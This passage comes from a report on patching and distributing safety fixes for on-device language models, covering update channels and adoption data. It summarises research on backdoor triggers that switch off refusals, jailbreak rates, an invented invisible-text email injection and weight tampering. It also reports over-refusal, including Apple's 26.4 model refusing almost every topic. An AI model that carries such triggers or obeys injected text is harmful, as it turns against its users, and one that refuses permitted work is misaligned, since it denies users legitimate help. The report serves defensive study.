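The table shows the traffic for one million devices. The first size is an assumption. The size of the five-embedding prefix assumes about 20,000 numbers at two bytes each, and the size of Apple's weights assumes 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, the compression reported in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). The Chrome figure is the installed size.

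| Fix | Per device | One million devices | Time at 20 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, blocked terms or instructions | 10 KB | 10 GB | Under a second |
| Five-embedding prefix | 40 KB | 40 GB | Under a second |
| 50-embedding prefix | 4.71 MB | 4.71 TB | 2 seconds |
| Adapter of the size Apple gives | 160 MB | 160 TB | About 1 minute |
| Apple's 3-billion-parameter weights | 750 MB | 750 TB | 5 minutes |
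| Chrome's on-device model | 4 GB | 4,000 TB | 27 minutes |
| Llama-2-7B, uncompressed | 13 GB | 13,000 TB | About 1.5 hours |

Phone and browser models are smaller than the 13 GB model in the published comparison, so a prefix saves less than the published ratio of 2,832 to 1. The savings are still large, at about 850 to 1 for Chrome's model and about 160 to 1 for Apple's.

For a company that already serves large updates, total traffic may matter less than the free space on each device. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reports that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space for its 4 GB model. A laptop with less space could still install a prefix or an adapter.

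### When a fix breaks something else

A safety fix can cause a regression, which means it makes something else worse. The most common regression is over-refusal, when the model turns down harmless requests. Even a small increase matters because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose a million phones each handle ten requests a day, and one request in 100,000 is an attack. A fix that stops every attack but wrongly refuses 1% more of the harmless requests would prevent 100 attacks a day and cause about 100,000 wrongful refusals. That may be worth it if the attacks steal passwords, but probably not if they only get the model to write rude poems.

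*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how bad over-refusal can get. One existing defence cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 24% to 2%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from 8% to 80.8%. These prompts merely sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program).

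Their own method, SafePatching, merged selected parts of two changes to the weights. One change came from training the model away from harmful answers, and the other from training it towards them, which makes it less likely to refuse. Jailbreak success fell to about 7% and wrong refusals to 3.3%, with ordinary ability unchanged. This was an early sign that a vendor can reduce both problems at once if it trains for both.

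Arif and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would also score zero on their harmful-request test. They measured MMLU only for the toxicity patch. Their printed examples give some cause for concern. The gender-bias patch for Vicuna-7B removed "he" and "she", but the patched model gave almost the same continuation, about a sociable person who enjoys travelling, to a sentence about a friend who likes grey and to another about a friend who likes collecting.

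In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found that a good MMLU score wouldn't be conclusive anyway. They collected 50 harmful prompts that each of eight models had answered. For each prompt they generated 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, misspellings and changes of punctuation or capitals) and ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. They then tested four activation steering methods on four of the models. These methods change a model's internal numbers while it runs but leave its stored weights unchanged.

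One steering method, CAST, raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 31% to 82%. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of similar but harmless prompts that it answered fell from 97% to 71%. On Gemma 4B, which is about small enough for a phone, CAST lowered that share from 99% to 77% and still let through 41% of the harmful prompts. With another steering method, AdaSteer, Gemma refused 88% of harmful prompts and answered 87% of harmless ones, so the damage depends heavily on the method and the model. Adapters and prefixes may behave differently from steering, but a vendor can test them in the same way.

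The structure of the request caused some of these wrong refusals. With a method called AlphaSteer, Llama seldom refused harmless questions that contained alarming words, but it often refused harmless questions structured like the harmful one. Testers who check only whether sensitive words trigger refusals would miss this.

Narrow fixes have the opposite fault, because they stop the reported prompt but leave the cause of the failure in place. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, study models with a secretly planted trigger, such as the words "current year: 2026", that switches off refusals. They argue that retraining on the one reported failure often teaches the model to refuse that prompt, while the trigger keeps working in other prompts. Their method measures which words in the report most influenced the unsafe answer, then puts those words into many other harmful prompts and trains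 the model to refuse them all.

A later fix can also undo an earlier one. Arif and colleagues trained a single patch on toxicity, then gender bias, then harmful requests. The toxicity rate was 43% after the first round and 85% after the third. Training a separate patch for each problem and attaching them all gave a rate of 93%, and averaging the patches gave 99%, which is hardly better than no patch. A vendor that ships a series of small fixes should therefore retest for every old flaw after each one, and fold the fixes into new weights when they start to interfere with each other.

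A fix can also break apps. An app that expects a list of dates may fail when the model returns a refusal, and new weights may break an adapter trained for the old ones. The vendor can catch some of these failures by testing popular apps with the new files before release.

A fix that passes every test run may still fail sometimes. The invented email attack worked in 124 of 200 runs before the fix. If it works in none of 200 runs afterwards, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and that estimate applies only to the wording tested.

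For that flaw, a reasonable plan would be to strip invisible text within days, train an adapter or prefix for the summariser over the following weeks, and add the same examples to the next full model's training data. Other flaws need a different first step.

| Situation | Start with | Test before release | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, attacks under way, one feature affected | Switch off the feature | Every route to the feature | Other features on the same weights stay exposed |
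| Attack has a recognisable form, such as invisible text | Filter rule | Reworded attacks; harmless text with the same form or words | Attackers change the form |
| Poor behaviour in ordinary use, with no attacker | Built-in instructions | The whole feature, including cases the change shouldn't affect | Small or uneven effect |
| Many wordings work, and a safer model exists to imitate | Prefix or adapter | Harmful variants, harmless neighbours and all earlier flaws | Over-refusal; loss of earlier fixes |
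| Flaw appears across features, or small fixes interfere | New weights | All features, adapters and major apps | Large download; broken adapters and apps |

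## How fixes travel to phones and computers

Once a fix has passed its tests, the vendor has to get it onto users' devices. Apple normally changes its on-device model when the owner updates the whole operating system, so a person who puts off system updates also puts off the new model. Google and Microsoft can send new model files separately, through a system service on Android, the browser's own updater in Chrome, and Windows Update on PCs.

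The vendors explain a good deal about how these channels work but much less about what happens when a new model turns out to be worse than the old one.

### Apple: a new model with a new system

Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for developers, lists two new versions of the on-device model in 2026. One came with the version 26.4 systems and the other with version 27. In both cases the model changes when a person updates the device, which works roughly like this:

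1. The device checks for a newer system. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS 26 Tahoe updates* (2026), a Mac first works out how long ago it last looked, then downloads a catalogue of the versions on offer.
2. The device downloads the parts it needs. For macOS 26.3, this came to 3.68 GB on a Mac with Apple's own chips.
3. The device sends Apple's server a digital fingerprint of each part, together with its own identification number and a random value. As Apple (2026) explains in its security guide, the server signs the update only if Apple still permits that version.
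4. The device restarts and checks the installed system against the version that Apple signed.
5. The new model files arrive, either during the update or shortly afterwards.

The model files can take a while to arrive. A reply in *Unable to download Apple Intelligence on iPhone 16 Pro* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, quotes Apple's advice that the models can start downloading after the system update, and that the download is fastest when the device is on Wi-Fi and connected to power. Apple says that Apple Intelligence in version 27 needs up to 14 GB of storage on its most capable devices and up to 8 GB on other iPhones, iPads and Macs, and temporarily needs more while new models replace old ones.

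A phone may therefore show the new system version before it has the new model. *IQ check on device vs PCC*, a post on a forum for people who manage Macs, lists the states that macOS records for each AI file, including "stalled", "out of space" and a mismatch between the version in use and the latest one available. Apple doesn't explain how long such a mismatch can last, so counts of phones on a given iOS version may somewhat overstate how many have the fix.

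Owners can generally undo a system update only for a short time. Apple stops signing old versions with known vulnerabilities, which prevents an attacker from putting one back on the device. This also helps with safety fixes, since someone who has updated can't easily return to a model that was easier to jailbreak. But it also means people can't easily go back when an update is bad.

Apple's 26.4 update seems to have caused problems for some apps. Apple told developers that its improved guardrails, or safety filters, would block harmless content less often. But in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app called Spatial Agents reported that the app had worked well on 26.3 and that the model now apologised and refused almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation". A second developer described the same problem. Two complaints don't show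 how common it was, and the apologies suggest that the refusals came from the new model rather than the filter. But Apple shipped the two together, so developers couldn't accept the new filter and keep the old model.

Developers can't opt out of the change either. In *For Model Control & Metadata*, another thread on the forum, an Apple engineer confirmed that an app cannot pin a version of the on-device model, as it could with a cloud model. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* recommends writing separate prompts for different operating system versions, such as one for 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4. The maker of Spatial Agents had already tried softening the prompts, but only very simple topics got through.

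Since iOS 27, two phones with the same system version may also run different models, so Apple would need to test a safety fix on both models. According to an Apple employee's reply in *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro*, the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max use the 20-billion-parameter model, while the iPhone 15 Pro and most later iPhones use the 3-billion-parameter model. The developer who asked had run the same 50 tasks on two phones with a test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and the iPhone 16 completed 30.

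### What else Apple can send

Apple's on-device AI is split into many files, so it is at least possible to replace one without the others. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) lists 28 sealed disk images, which Apple calls cryptexes, that macOS 26.2 loads when AI features are on. One holds security certificates. Separate images cover the base language model, tasks such as summarising and proofreading, and a safety filter for generated code. macOS checks each image for tampering before using it. According to the same site's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival*, the images took up 7.2 GB on macOS 15.5 and sat in a folder for downloadable assets, outside the sealed part of the system.

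*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) describes three ways that Apple delivers the smaller models it uses for jobs such as sorting text messages. Some models are part of the sealed system and change only when the system is updated. Others download on demand. A third route, TrialAssets, delivers alternative versions for comparison and doesn't depend on a system update.

Small settings may travel the same way. On their test device, Agyemang and colleagues found a file with "trial" in its name that held the cut-off scores for the US English message filter. A message counted as promotional only if it scored at least 0.85. If Apple can send that file alone, it can make the filter stricter or looser with a download of a few kilobytes. But delivery in pieces can cause failures. In one session, a Brazilian Portuguese model failed to load because a file it needed hadn't arrived.

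The language model's safety filter also appears to have its own download. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a thread on the developer forum, an app's request failed because the device couldn't find a safety model, whose name suggests it has 300 million parameters. A suggested fix was to open the Apple Intelligence settings page while on Wi-Fi, which should make the device download missing files. The app received a warning about unsafe content, so the software seems to block requests when the filter is missing rather than run without it. Another thread, *Foundation Model Framework*, contains a similar error about a set of files called "FM.Overrides". These may be corrections applied on top of the model, though this is only a guess from the name.

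There is one hint that Apple has used this ability, but it is weak and concerns test software. A commenter on the blog of a developer called Natasha said that people testing the first beta of version 26 got a model update through the settings page, without a new system version. However, the AI files in macOS 15.5 had the same build time as the system files, which suggests they were released together, and Apple tells developers to expect new models with new systems. Apple can probably replace a model or filter between system updates, but it has not documented sending a safety fix that way.

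Apple has a channel for urgent security fixes called Background Security Improvements, a name it introduced with version 26.1. These small updates install automatically by default. They repair components such as Safari, its WebKit engine and other critical system libraries, according to Apple's *Background Security Improvements support*. Updates that involve the operating system need a restart. Apple says a laptop with its own chips needs only 10% battery to install them.

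Only devices on the latest system version can get these updates. When Apple released one in March 2026, it went to people with version 26.3.1 or, on one laptop model, 26.3.2, and everyone else had to wait for a full update. TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026) describes the eligible group as probably small and says it was unclear when the automatic installation would happen.

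Apple has not documented whether this channel could deliver a new adapter or new weights for a model. The channel patches sealed disk images, and Apple's AI files are also sealed disk images, but the system images it patches are on a different part of the disk. Apple's descriptions of the channel don't mention models. Apple's *About the security content of Background Security Improvements for iOS 26.3.1* (2026) lists a single coding error in WebKit. For the invented email flaw, Apple could probably use the channel to strip invisible text from emails if the code that prepares them for the model were in a system library.

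These small updates are easy to reverse because each one comes with an "antipatch" that restores the old files. Removing one also removes all the others installed since the last system update, including any that worked well. Apple can also withdraw the most recent one from everybody's devices. Devices check whether particular apps crash much more often after an update and, if so, offer to remove the update. This check can catch coding errors that cause crashes, but it would miss a model that had started refusing harmless requests.

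Outside developers used to have their own way to deliver fixes, because each phone could download a matching custom adapter from the developer's server. Apple has since dropped custom adapters. In *Adapter Problem*, another forum thread, it suggests that developers use the models already on people's devices or supply their own. An app that relied on an adapter to correct unsafe answers loses that correction when its user moves to version 27, unless the developer has rebuilt the correction another way.

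### Android: model updates through AICore

Google can update Gemini Nano without waiting for a new version of Android. AICore manages the updates for every app that uses the model. AICore has no direct access to the internet, so a separate open-source component, Private Compute Services, handles the downloads. Google presents this arrangement as a privacy measure.

Google's *About Android AICore* states that the model updates in the background, but it doesn't give a schedule or mention any need for Wi-Fi or charging. Users can't tell from this page when a fix will arrive.

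Google gives more detail on reversing an update. The phone keeps the old and new models for up to three days, so it can switch back immediately if the new one "encounters an error". Once the system determines that the new model is stable, it deletes the old one. After that, switching back would require downloading gigabytes again.

Keeping the old model for three days probably gives enough time to catch a new one that crashes or won't load. That may be too short to catch one that gives worse answers, because people have to notice the change and report it before Google can act, and the old copy could be gone before the first complaint. If the new model contained a safety fix, switching back also restores the flaw, which ordinary users may not realize.

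Until June 2026, Google distributed AICore itself as an ordinary app through the Play Store. Jetstream Blog's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services* (2026) reports that a release on about 10 June moved it into System Services, a group of components that Android needs to work properly, and that future updates will come with that group. If the release number, 20260430, is a build date, about six weeks passed before the build reached phones.

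The move applies to the AICore software, and the weights are still downloaded separately. A safety filter fix could presumably come with either, since AICore manages both. Google doesn't say in its guides which it would use, or what changed in each model version.

If Google has to switch off Gemini Nano, apps can keep working through a hybrid service that Google offers developers. It sends requests to a larger Gemini model in the cloud when Nano is unavailable on the device. Users' prompts would then leave their phones.

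### Chrome: separate checks for models and adapters

Chrome's update process is the best documented of the four. The browser first downloads Gemini Nano when a website requests one of Chrome's AI features. Google says Chrome then checks for a new base model each time the browser starts and for new adapters every day.

This gives adapters an advantage besides their size. Suppose someone leaves Chrome open and restarts it once every two weeks. If Google releases a new base model at a random point between restarts, Chrome will check for it a week later on average, and up to two weeks later. It will check for a new adapter within about a day. A vendor that can choose either fix could reasonably send the adapter first for that reason alone.

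Every update to Chrome's base model is a full download. According to Google, the weights can differ a great deal between versions, and working out and applying only the differences can be slow for such large files. Chrome keeps using the old model during the download, then switches to the new one without a restart, although a request in progress at that moment may fail. Google also has to build and test matching adapters before releasing a fix to the weights.

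Chrome skips the initial free-space check if a model is already on the device, so an update can start with less free space than a first download needs. If free space later falls below a threshold, Chrome deletes the model, even while somebody is using it. It also deletes the model when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the user has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for having it, which may include using an AI feature.

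These deletions help with safety more than they might seem to. A model that is no longer on the laptop can't follow a malicious instruction, and Chrome won't download it again until a website asks for it, by which time the new copy will presumably include the latest fixes. People who never use the feature may thus drop out of the exposed group without installing anything. (The browser still has to run to delete the file.)

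Users can look up their model version on one of Chrome's internal pages, but websites can't read it. So a website can't turn off its AI feature only for visitors who still have an old version with a known flaw. Google also describes no way to return to the previous model, so it would presumably fix a bad update by releasing another.

### Windows: monthly packages with short notes

Microsoft sends its Phi Silica model through Windows Update, as a separate download from the rest of Windows. *KB5124880* (2026), the support article for the August 2026 release on Intel-powered Copilot+ PCs, says that the update downloads and installs automatically. The PC must already have the latest cumulative update, the regular package of Windows fixes. Someone who pauses Windows updates for a month therefore also delays the model fix.

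Each chip maker's PCs need their own package. Microsoft's *Release history of AI components* lists one Phi Silica package on 25 April 2025, three on 28 May and three on 26 June, presumably one each for Qualcomm, Intel and AMD chips. One of the June packages had a different version number from the other two. A finder who tests a fix on an Intel laptop can't assume that it works, or has even arrived, on a Qualcomm one.

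The gaps between those releases were 33 and 29 days. If Microsoft kept to this schedule, a finished fix would wait about two weeks on average for the next release, or a month if it just missed one. That wait would count towards repair time, though Microsoft could release an urgent fix early.

The notes say almost nothing about what the packages contain. Microsoft's *KB5066125* (2025) says that the August 2025 package for Qualcomm PCs "includes improvements", and the article from a year later calls its package "a new release". Neither mentions a flaw, a filter or a change in behaviour. Both explain how to confirm the version in the update history, so an owner can check that the package arrived but not what it fixed. Neither article describes a way to remove the package.

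Apple's notes on its models are a little fuller, but they give much less detail than its notes on ordinary security flaws. For the WebKit error in March 2026, Apple published the affected component, the possible harm, the type of repair, a public identifier and the finder's name. For the 26.4 model, it listed better instruction-following and fewer mistaken blocks. A researcher who had reported a prompt injection could not tell from those notes whether Apple had fixed it, and would have to run the attack again.

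### Models inside other companies' apps

Many apps include their own model instead of using the one in the operating system. The model's maker then can't send a fix directly to the device. When the maker publishes a repaired version, the app's developer has to notice it, adapt the new files to the app, test them and release them. Until then, every user of the app is still running the unrepaired model, which is the same upstream patch gap that Willis describes for chips and drivers.

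On Apple's systems, a developer may not have to release a new version of the app to fix its model. Apple's Background Assets service can deliver the model as a separate "asset pack". Crosley explains in *On Demand Resources Is Deprecated* that developers upload these packs to Apple, which reviews them separately from the app. Apple hosts up to 200 packs and 200 GB for each app, enough for several sizes of model and a few old versions.

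Under Apple's older service, the system could delete downloaded files to free up space. With Background Assets, each pack stays on the device until the app's code removes it. A developer who sends a repaired model should therefore also make the app stop using the old pack and delete it, which won't happen if the developer has abandoned the app.

Independence from Apple's updates has advantages too. The second developer in the 26.4 thread got around the refusals by switching to a custom model for the affected features. Apple's next system update wouldn't change how that model behaved, but Apple also wouldn't fix any flaws found in it.

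### Open-weight models that users have downloaded

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama-2. The downloaded weights are an ordinary file on the user's laptop, and the publisher cannot change it remotely. The publisher can post a repaired version and take down the old one, but this affects only future downloads.

To get the fix, the user has to hear about it, find the right version, download several gigabytes and point their software to the new file. Many people use a modified copy of the model, such as one that a volunteer compressed or somebody trained further for a particular purpose, and the maker of that copy has to repeat the work on the repaired model. A safety patch that fits any customised copy of the same base model would save some of this work, but the user would still have to install it.

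The program that runs the model may be a better place for a fix than the model itself. If the program has its own updater, its developer can add a filter or warn people who load a version of the model with a known flaw. Somebody who wants to jailbreak the model can use another program or keep the old file, but the update could still protect people from prompt injection.

Vendors that control the whole device can make old or altered files harder, but not impossible, to use. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of a small Apple model that decides how to present suggestions, and the model's answer flipped on seven of eight test inputs. Apple's software ran the altered file without reporting a problem. They needed a device with its system protections disabled to make the edit, whereas editing an open-weight model requires only a copy of the file.

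### The channels compared

The table lists what the vendors document, with guesses marked "probably".

| Channel | What starts an update | Download | Conditions | Way back | What users can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: system update | The owner or automatic updates install a new system | Needed system parts, then model files | Battery, storage, restart; Wi-Fi and power advised for models | None once Apple stops signing the old version | Brief notes on model behaviour |
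| Apple: separate AI files | Missing files; other triggers undocumented | One or more model, filter or settings files | Storage; Wi-Fi advised | Undocumented | Little beyond error messages |
| Apple: Background Security Improvements | Automatic by default | Small patch; probably code around the model, not weights | Latest system version; usually a restart; low battery minimum | Owner or Apple can remove it | Detailed notes on coding errors |
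| Android: AICore | Background update; schedule undocumented | New model | Supported device with room for two models; Wi-Fi and charging rules undocumented | Old model kept for up to three days | No list of changes in Google's guides |
| Chrome: base model | Check at browser start | Full model each time | Suitable hardware; initial space check waived | Undocumented | Version on an internal page |
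| Chrome: adapter | Daily check | Adapter only | Matching base model | Undocumented | No separate notes in Google's guide |
| Windows: Phi Silica | Windows Update | Package for one chip maker | Latest cumulative update | Undocumented | Version number; "improvements" or "new release" |
| Model inside an app | The app's developer releases new files | New app version or asset pack | Store review; developer still active | Up to the developer | Up to the developer |
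| Open-weight copy | The user decides to replace it | Usually the whole model | User knows about the fix and has storage | Keep the old file | Whatever the publisher posts |

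## How quickly devices install updates: the measurements

Devices install a vendor's fix at different times. Apple and Google can presumably count the devices that have it, but they publish little of this data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from samples that other people collect for their own purposes, such as deciding which old versions an app should support. Almost all of it concerns operating systems and security patches rather than AI models.

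A routine update can reach most iPhones in about five weeks, while a yearly major version takes two to four months. Android owners often have to wait weeks for their phone's manufacturer to release an update before they can install it.

### How to count updated devices

| Method | What it counts | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| App store records | Devices that used the store on a given day | Misses devices that seldom use the store |
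| App telemetry | Devices with apps that report the system version to an analytics company | Reflects the people who use those apps |
| Web traffic | Visits to websites, sorted by the version the browser reports | Heavy users count more often; browsers may report the wrong version |
| Managed fleets | Phones enrolled in an employer's management software | Employers may require updates or hold them back |
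| Firmware records | Updates that manufacturers have released | Leaves out the time until owners install them |

The first four methods miss phones that are switched off, but this hardly matters for safety because those phones aren't running the model. A bigger problem is that each sample contains particular kinds of people. TelemetryDeck, an analytics company whose code developers build into their apps, warns in *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) that its data come mostly from American and European apps and lean towards small, independent developers. People who seek out such apps may well update sooner than average.

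Adoption figures can differ a lot between samples even when nothing has gone wrong with the measurement. Pixel Envy's *Third-Party Browsers Report Different iOS Version Numbers Than Safari* gives three figures for iOS 18's share in January 2025: about 78% from TelemetryDeck, 68% of all iPhones from Apple, and 63% from StatCounter, which measures web traffic. Any single figure could easily be off by ten points. Following one sample over time is usually safer than comparing two.

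### The StatCounter error of January 2026

Tracking one sample over time gives misleading results if the measurement method breaks partway through. In early January 2026, StatCounter's data implied that only about 15% of iPhone users had installed iOS 26 four months after its release, compared with 63% for iOS 18 a year earlier. News sites reported a collapse in adoption, and some suggested that people were avoiding Liquid Glass, the new version's translucent design. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Shows Unusually Slow Adoption Months After Release* (2026) added that 25.7% of the site's own visitors had iOS 26, whereas 89.3% had been on iOS 18 a year before.

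The cause was the user agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to identify itself. Safari used to include the phone's system version in it. Fulgham (2025) explains in *Revise frozen Safari UA iOS version to 18_6_2* that many websites broke because they couldn't recognise that 26 was higher than 18. Apple's engineers froze the reported version at 18.6 to fix this, and decided to keep it frozen because this also gives websites one less detail for tracking people. Apple's *Safari 26 Release Notes* mention the frozen version, but StatCounter kept reading it as the real one and counted most iOS 26 phones as iOS 18.

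The 15% came mainly from people who used Chrome or another browser that still reported the real iOS version, according to Pixel Envy's *Updating the Record on iOS 26 Usage Share*. StatCounter could have avoided the mistake, because the string still included Safari's own version number, which reveals the system version on an iPhone. StatCounter confirmed the error to the German technology site heise (*iOS 26 Usage*, 2026).

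Daring Fireball's *The iOS 26 Adoption Rate Is Not Bizarrely Low* (2026) cites better data from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. In that data, iOS 26 was at 50% in January 2026, compared with 72% for iOS 18 a year earlier. TelemetryDeck's figures were 55% and 78%. Adoption was therefore a little over 20 points lower than the year before, rather than nearly 50.

The MacRumors visitor data had the same fault, so they did not independently confirm the apparent collapse. App telemetry was a better check because an app can read the system version directly from the phone. Anyone deciding when to publish a flaw should look for this kind of check, since the wrong figure would have suggested that 85% of iPhones lacked the new system when only about half did.

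### Major versions on iPhones

Apple publishes its own iOS adoption figures only about twice a year, according to Daring Fireball's *Let’s Keep an Eye on Apple’s Own iOS Adoption Numbers* (2026). The figures cover devices that "transacted" on the App Store on a particular day. Pixel Envy's *Apple Updates Its Own iOS Version Figures* (2026) points out that the meaning of "transacted" isn't entirely clear. Updating apps overnight might be enough for a phone to count, or its owner might have to download something.

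The table combines figures from Miller's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). "Recent" iPhones are models Apple introduced in the four years before the count.

| Version | Date of count | Days since release | Recent iPhones | All iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18 | 21 January 2025 | 127 | 76% | 68% |
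| iOS 26 | 12 February 2026 | 150 | 74% | 66% |
| iOS 18 | 5 June 2025 | 262 | 88% | 82% |
| iOS 26 | 7 June 2026 | 265 | 86% | 79% |

At the February count, iOS 26 had been available for 23 days longer than iOS 18 had at its first count, yet iOS 26's share was two points lower. It was still slightly behind in June. The last devices were slow to update. The share of all iPhones on iOS 26 rose by only 13 points in the 115 days between the February and June counts, and in June one in five still had an older system. iPads were slower, with 79% of recent models and 68% of all iPads on the new version.

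iOS 27 has followed a different course. Apple released it on 14 September 2026, and TelemetryDeck had it at just over 16% by the end of that month, compared with 29% for iOS 26 at the same point in 2025. It then overtook its predecessor. Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*, gives TelemetryDeck's figures for 3 December, when iOS 27 had reached 60.7% after 80 days. iOS 26 had managed about 40.5% after 76 days. On that December date, 32.3% of devices were still on iOS 26, 5.4% on iOS 18 and 1.7% on something older.

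### Apple's staged automatic updates

Much of the difference between those two curves probably comes from Apple's decisions rather than users' preferences. For years Apple has encouraged people to turn on automatic updates when they set up an iPhone, and most owners wait for updates to install automatically. But Apple doesn't send a new major version to all of them on the first day. According to Daring Fireball, some people first install it by choice, and a wave of automatic updates usually starts about two months after the September release. For iOS 26, that wave came about two weeks later than usual, and another began in mid-January.

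This reading of the curves comes from an outsider, not Apple, but the data fit it well. TelemetryDeck recorded that iOS 26 adoption rose about 11 percentage points over October and November 2025 combined, then about 15 points in December alone. David Smith, who makes the Widgetsmith app, saw the same surges among his apps' users and concluded that Apple fully controlled the rate.

In 2026 Apple seems to have acted sooner. Until 8 October, the iPhone's update screen listed iOS 27 in a smaller "Also Available" section. MacRumors reported that Apple made iOS 27 the prominent update that day and moved the latest iOS 26 release to the smaller section. By the end of the month, iOS 27's share had more than doubled.

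Some people did avoid iOS 26 because of its Liquid Glass design, which could explain the update's slow start but not the sudden surges in installations several months later. Pixel Envy first suspected that users were holding back, but came to think that Apple had started pushing the update later.

A gradual release lets the vendor spot a bad update before everyone has it, which would have helped the developers whose apps started refusing harmless topics on version 26.4. It also leaves more devices exposed. Suppose a vendor offers a fix to an equal share of its phones each day for 30 days, and each phone installs it at once. The average phone then waits 15 days, which adds 15 million device-days of exposure for every million phones. That may be acceptable for new weights that could break other features, especially if no attacker knows about the flaw, but it would be hard to justify for a filter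 rule that the vendor can easily reverse.

### Point releases spread faster

Between major versions, Apple ships point releases such as iOS 26.5 and 26.6, which spread much faster. TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) first shows iOS 26.6 among the most used versions in the last week of July 2026. By the start of September, about five weeks later, it was on over 60% of devices. iOS 26 took about 15 weeks to reach 55%.

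Uptake was higher among devices already running iOS 26. These made up about 86.5% of all devices at the time, and roughly 70% of them had moved to the newest point release. Point releases are smaller and rarely change how the phone looks, which probably helps. TelemetryDeck also suspects that Apple has pushed them harder since 26.2.

Each point release loses users as soon as the next one appears, so its highest share can be misleading:

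| Version | Highest share of devices | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.2 | Over 67% | February |
| iOS 26.3 | Over 64% | March |
| iOS 26.4 | Over 55% | First half of May |
| iOS 26.5 | Just under 80% | July |
| iOS 26.6 | Over 60% | Beginning of September |

The 55% for iOS 26.4 does not mean that 45% of devices missed whatever it fixed. A phone that moves from 26.4 to 26.5 drops out of the first count but keeps the repair, so a fair count has to include every later version. Take a fix that first appeared in 26.5 and that Apple carried into iOS 27. At the end of October 2026, only 11.6% of devices were on 26.5 itself. Adding 26.6 (36.3%), 27.0 (31.9%) and 27.2 (8.4%) brings the protected share to about 88%. (TelemetryDeck's chart of major versions gives iOS 27 a slightly lower total, which would make it 84%.)

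A point release spreads this quickly only among devices that already have the current major version. Someone still on iOS 18 in July 2026 had to install iOS 26, including its new design, to get a fix that Apple had released only in 26.6. A fix released in October, when many people are still on the previous major version, may therefore take much longer to reach devices than the same fix released in June.

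### Android: when manufacturers release the update

Apple makes both the iPhone and its software. On Android, Google publishes a monthly bulletin of flaws and patches, and each manufacturer has to adapt the patches to its own phones. Mobile carriers may test the result and ask for changes. The phone's settings show a "security patch level", a date that indicates which bulletins the manufacturer has covered.

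*50 Shades of Support*, a 2024 conference paper by Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, measured the manufacturer's part of this delay. The team gathered about 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023, covering 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. Samsung has no single list of these records, so the team tried almost half a million combinations of phone model and country or carrier code and found 21,461 with an update history. For each update, they calculated the release delay, which is the time between Google publishing a patch level and the manufacturer releasing firmware that contains it.

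| Manufacturer | Average release delay | Average number of security updates per device |
|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Monthly throughout support |
| Xiaomi | 32 days | 3 |
| Oppo | 35 days | 8 |
| Samsung | 140 days | 16.5 |

Samsung's average delay makes it look far worse than it is, because Samsung labelled some very old patches years after Google had published them. Of the 256 Samsung devices with usable data, 211 had an average delay below 70 days. Xiaomi released its firmware fairly promptly, but a typical device got only three updates in its whole life, so the delay figures make Xiaomi look better than it is.

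The delay also depends on the type of support. It was about 24 days for phones on a monthly schedule, 41 for those on a quarterly schedule, and 63 for those that Samsung updates twice a year. Updating Samsung phones is particularly hard because the different models, countries and carriers require about 20,000 variations of each update. About 97% of the records in the study are Samsung's, so any total across manufacturers mostly reflects Samsung's results.

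*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covers 567,000 records up to 2024 from 904 devices, six manufacturers and 98 countries. It again found notable differences in timing between manufacturers, types of device and regions. Both studies measure when a manufacturer made an update available, so their data don't show whether a phone's owner installed it that night or ignored it for a year.

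### Android: when owners install it

In one week of January 2024, Microsoft researchers recorded the patch levels of millions of Android devices using data from Intune, software that employers use to manage phones. For each of the 100 most common models, they compared the newest patch level on any phone with the median phone's. The newest patch level shows roughly what the manufacturer has released, and the gap between the two shows how far owners or employers lag behind.

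Of the 100 models, 61 had a patch available that was no more than a month old, and 81 had one no more than three months old. But for 32 models, the median phone was at least two months behind the newest patch, and for six it was at least ten months behind. At least three of those six were built for commercial use, and Microsoft suspects that the businesses managing these phones delayed updates to protect critical work.

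Phones whose makers had made firmer promises about updates were more up to date. Google keeps a list of devices it recommends for businesses. For 47 of the 50 listed models most common in offices, the median phone was within two months of the newest patch. iPhones and iPads in the same data still moved to new versions faster than Android phones as a whole.

### Where the days go

*Deploying Android Security Updates*, by Jones, Yen and colleagues, is older but is the best source for a full split of the delay between manufacturer, carrier and user. It covers August 2015 to December 2019. The researchers compared the dates of almost 1,900 update announcements from the four largest US carriers with the dates of Google's bulletins. To see when owners installed the updates, they used anonymised records from a social network with 9.1 million user accounts. The network's app reported the phone's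 software build each time somebody used it, which showed when a new build first appeared.

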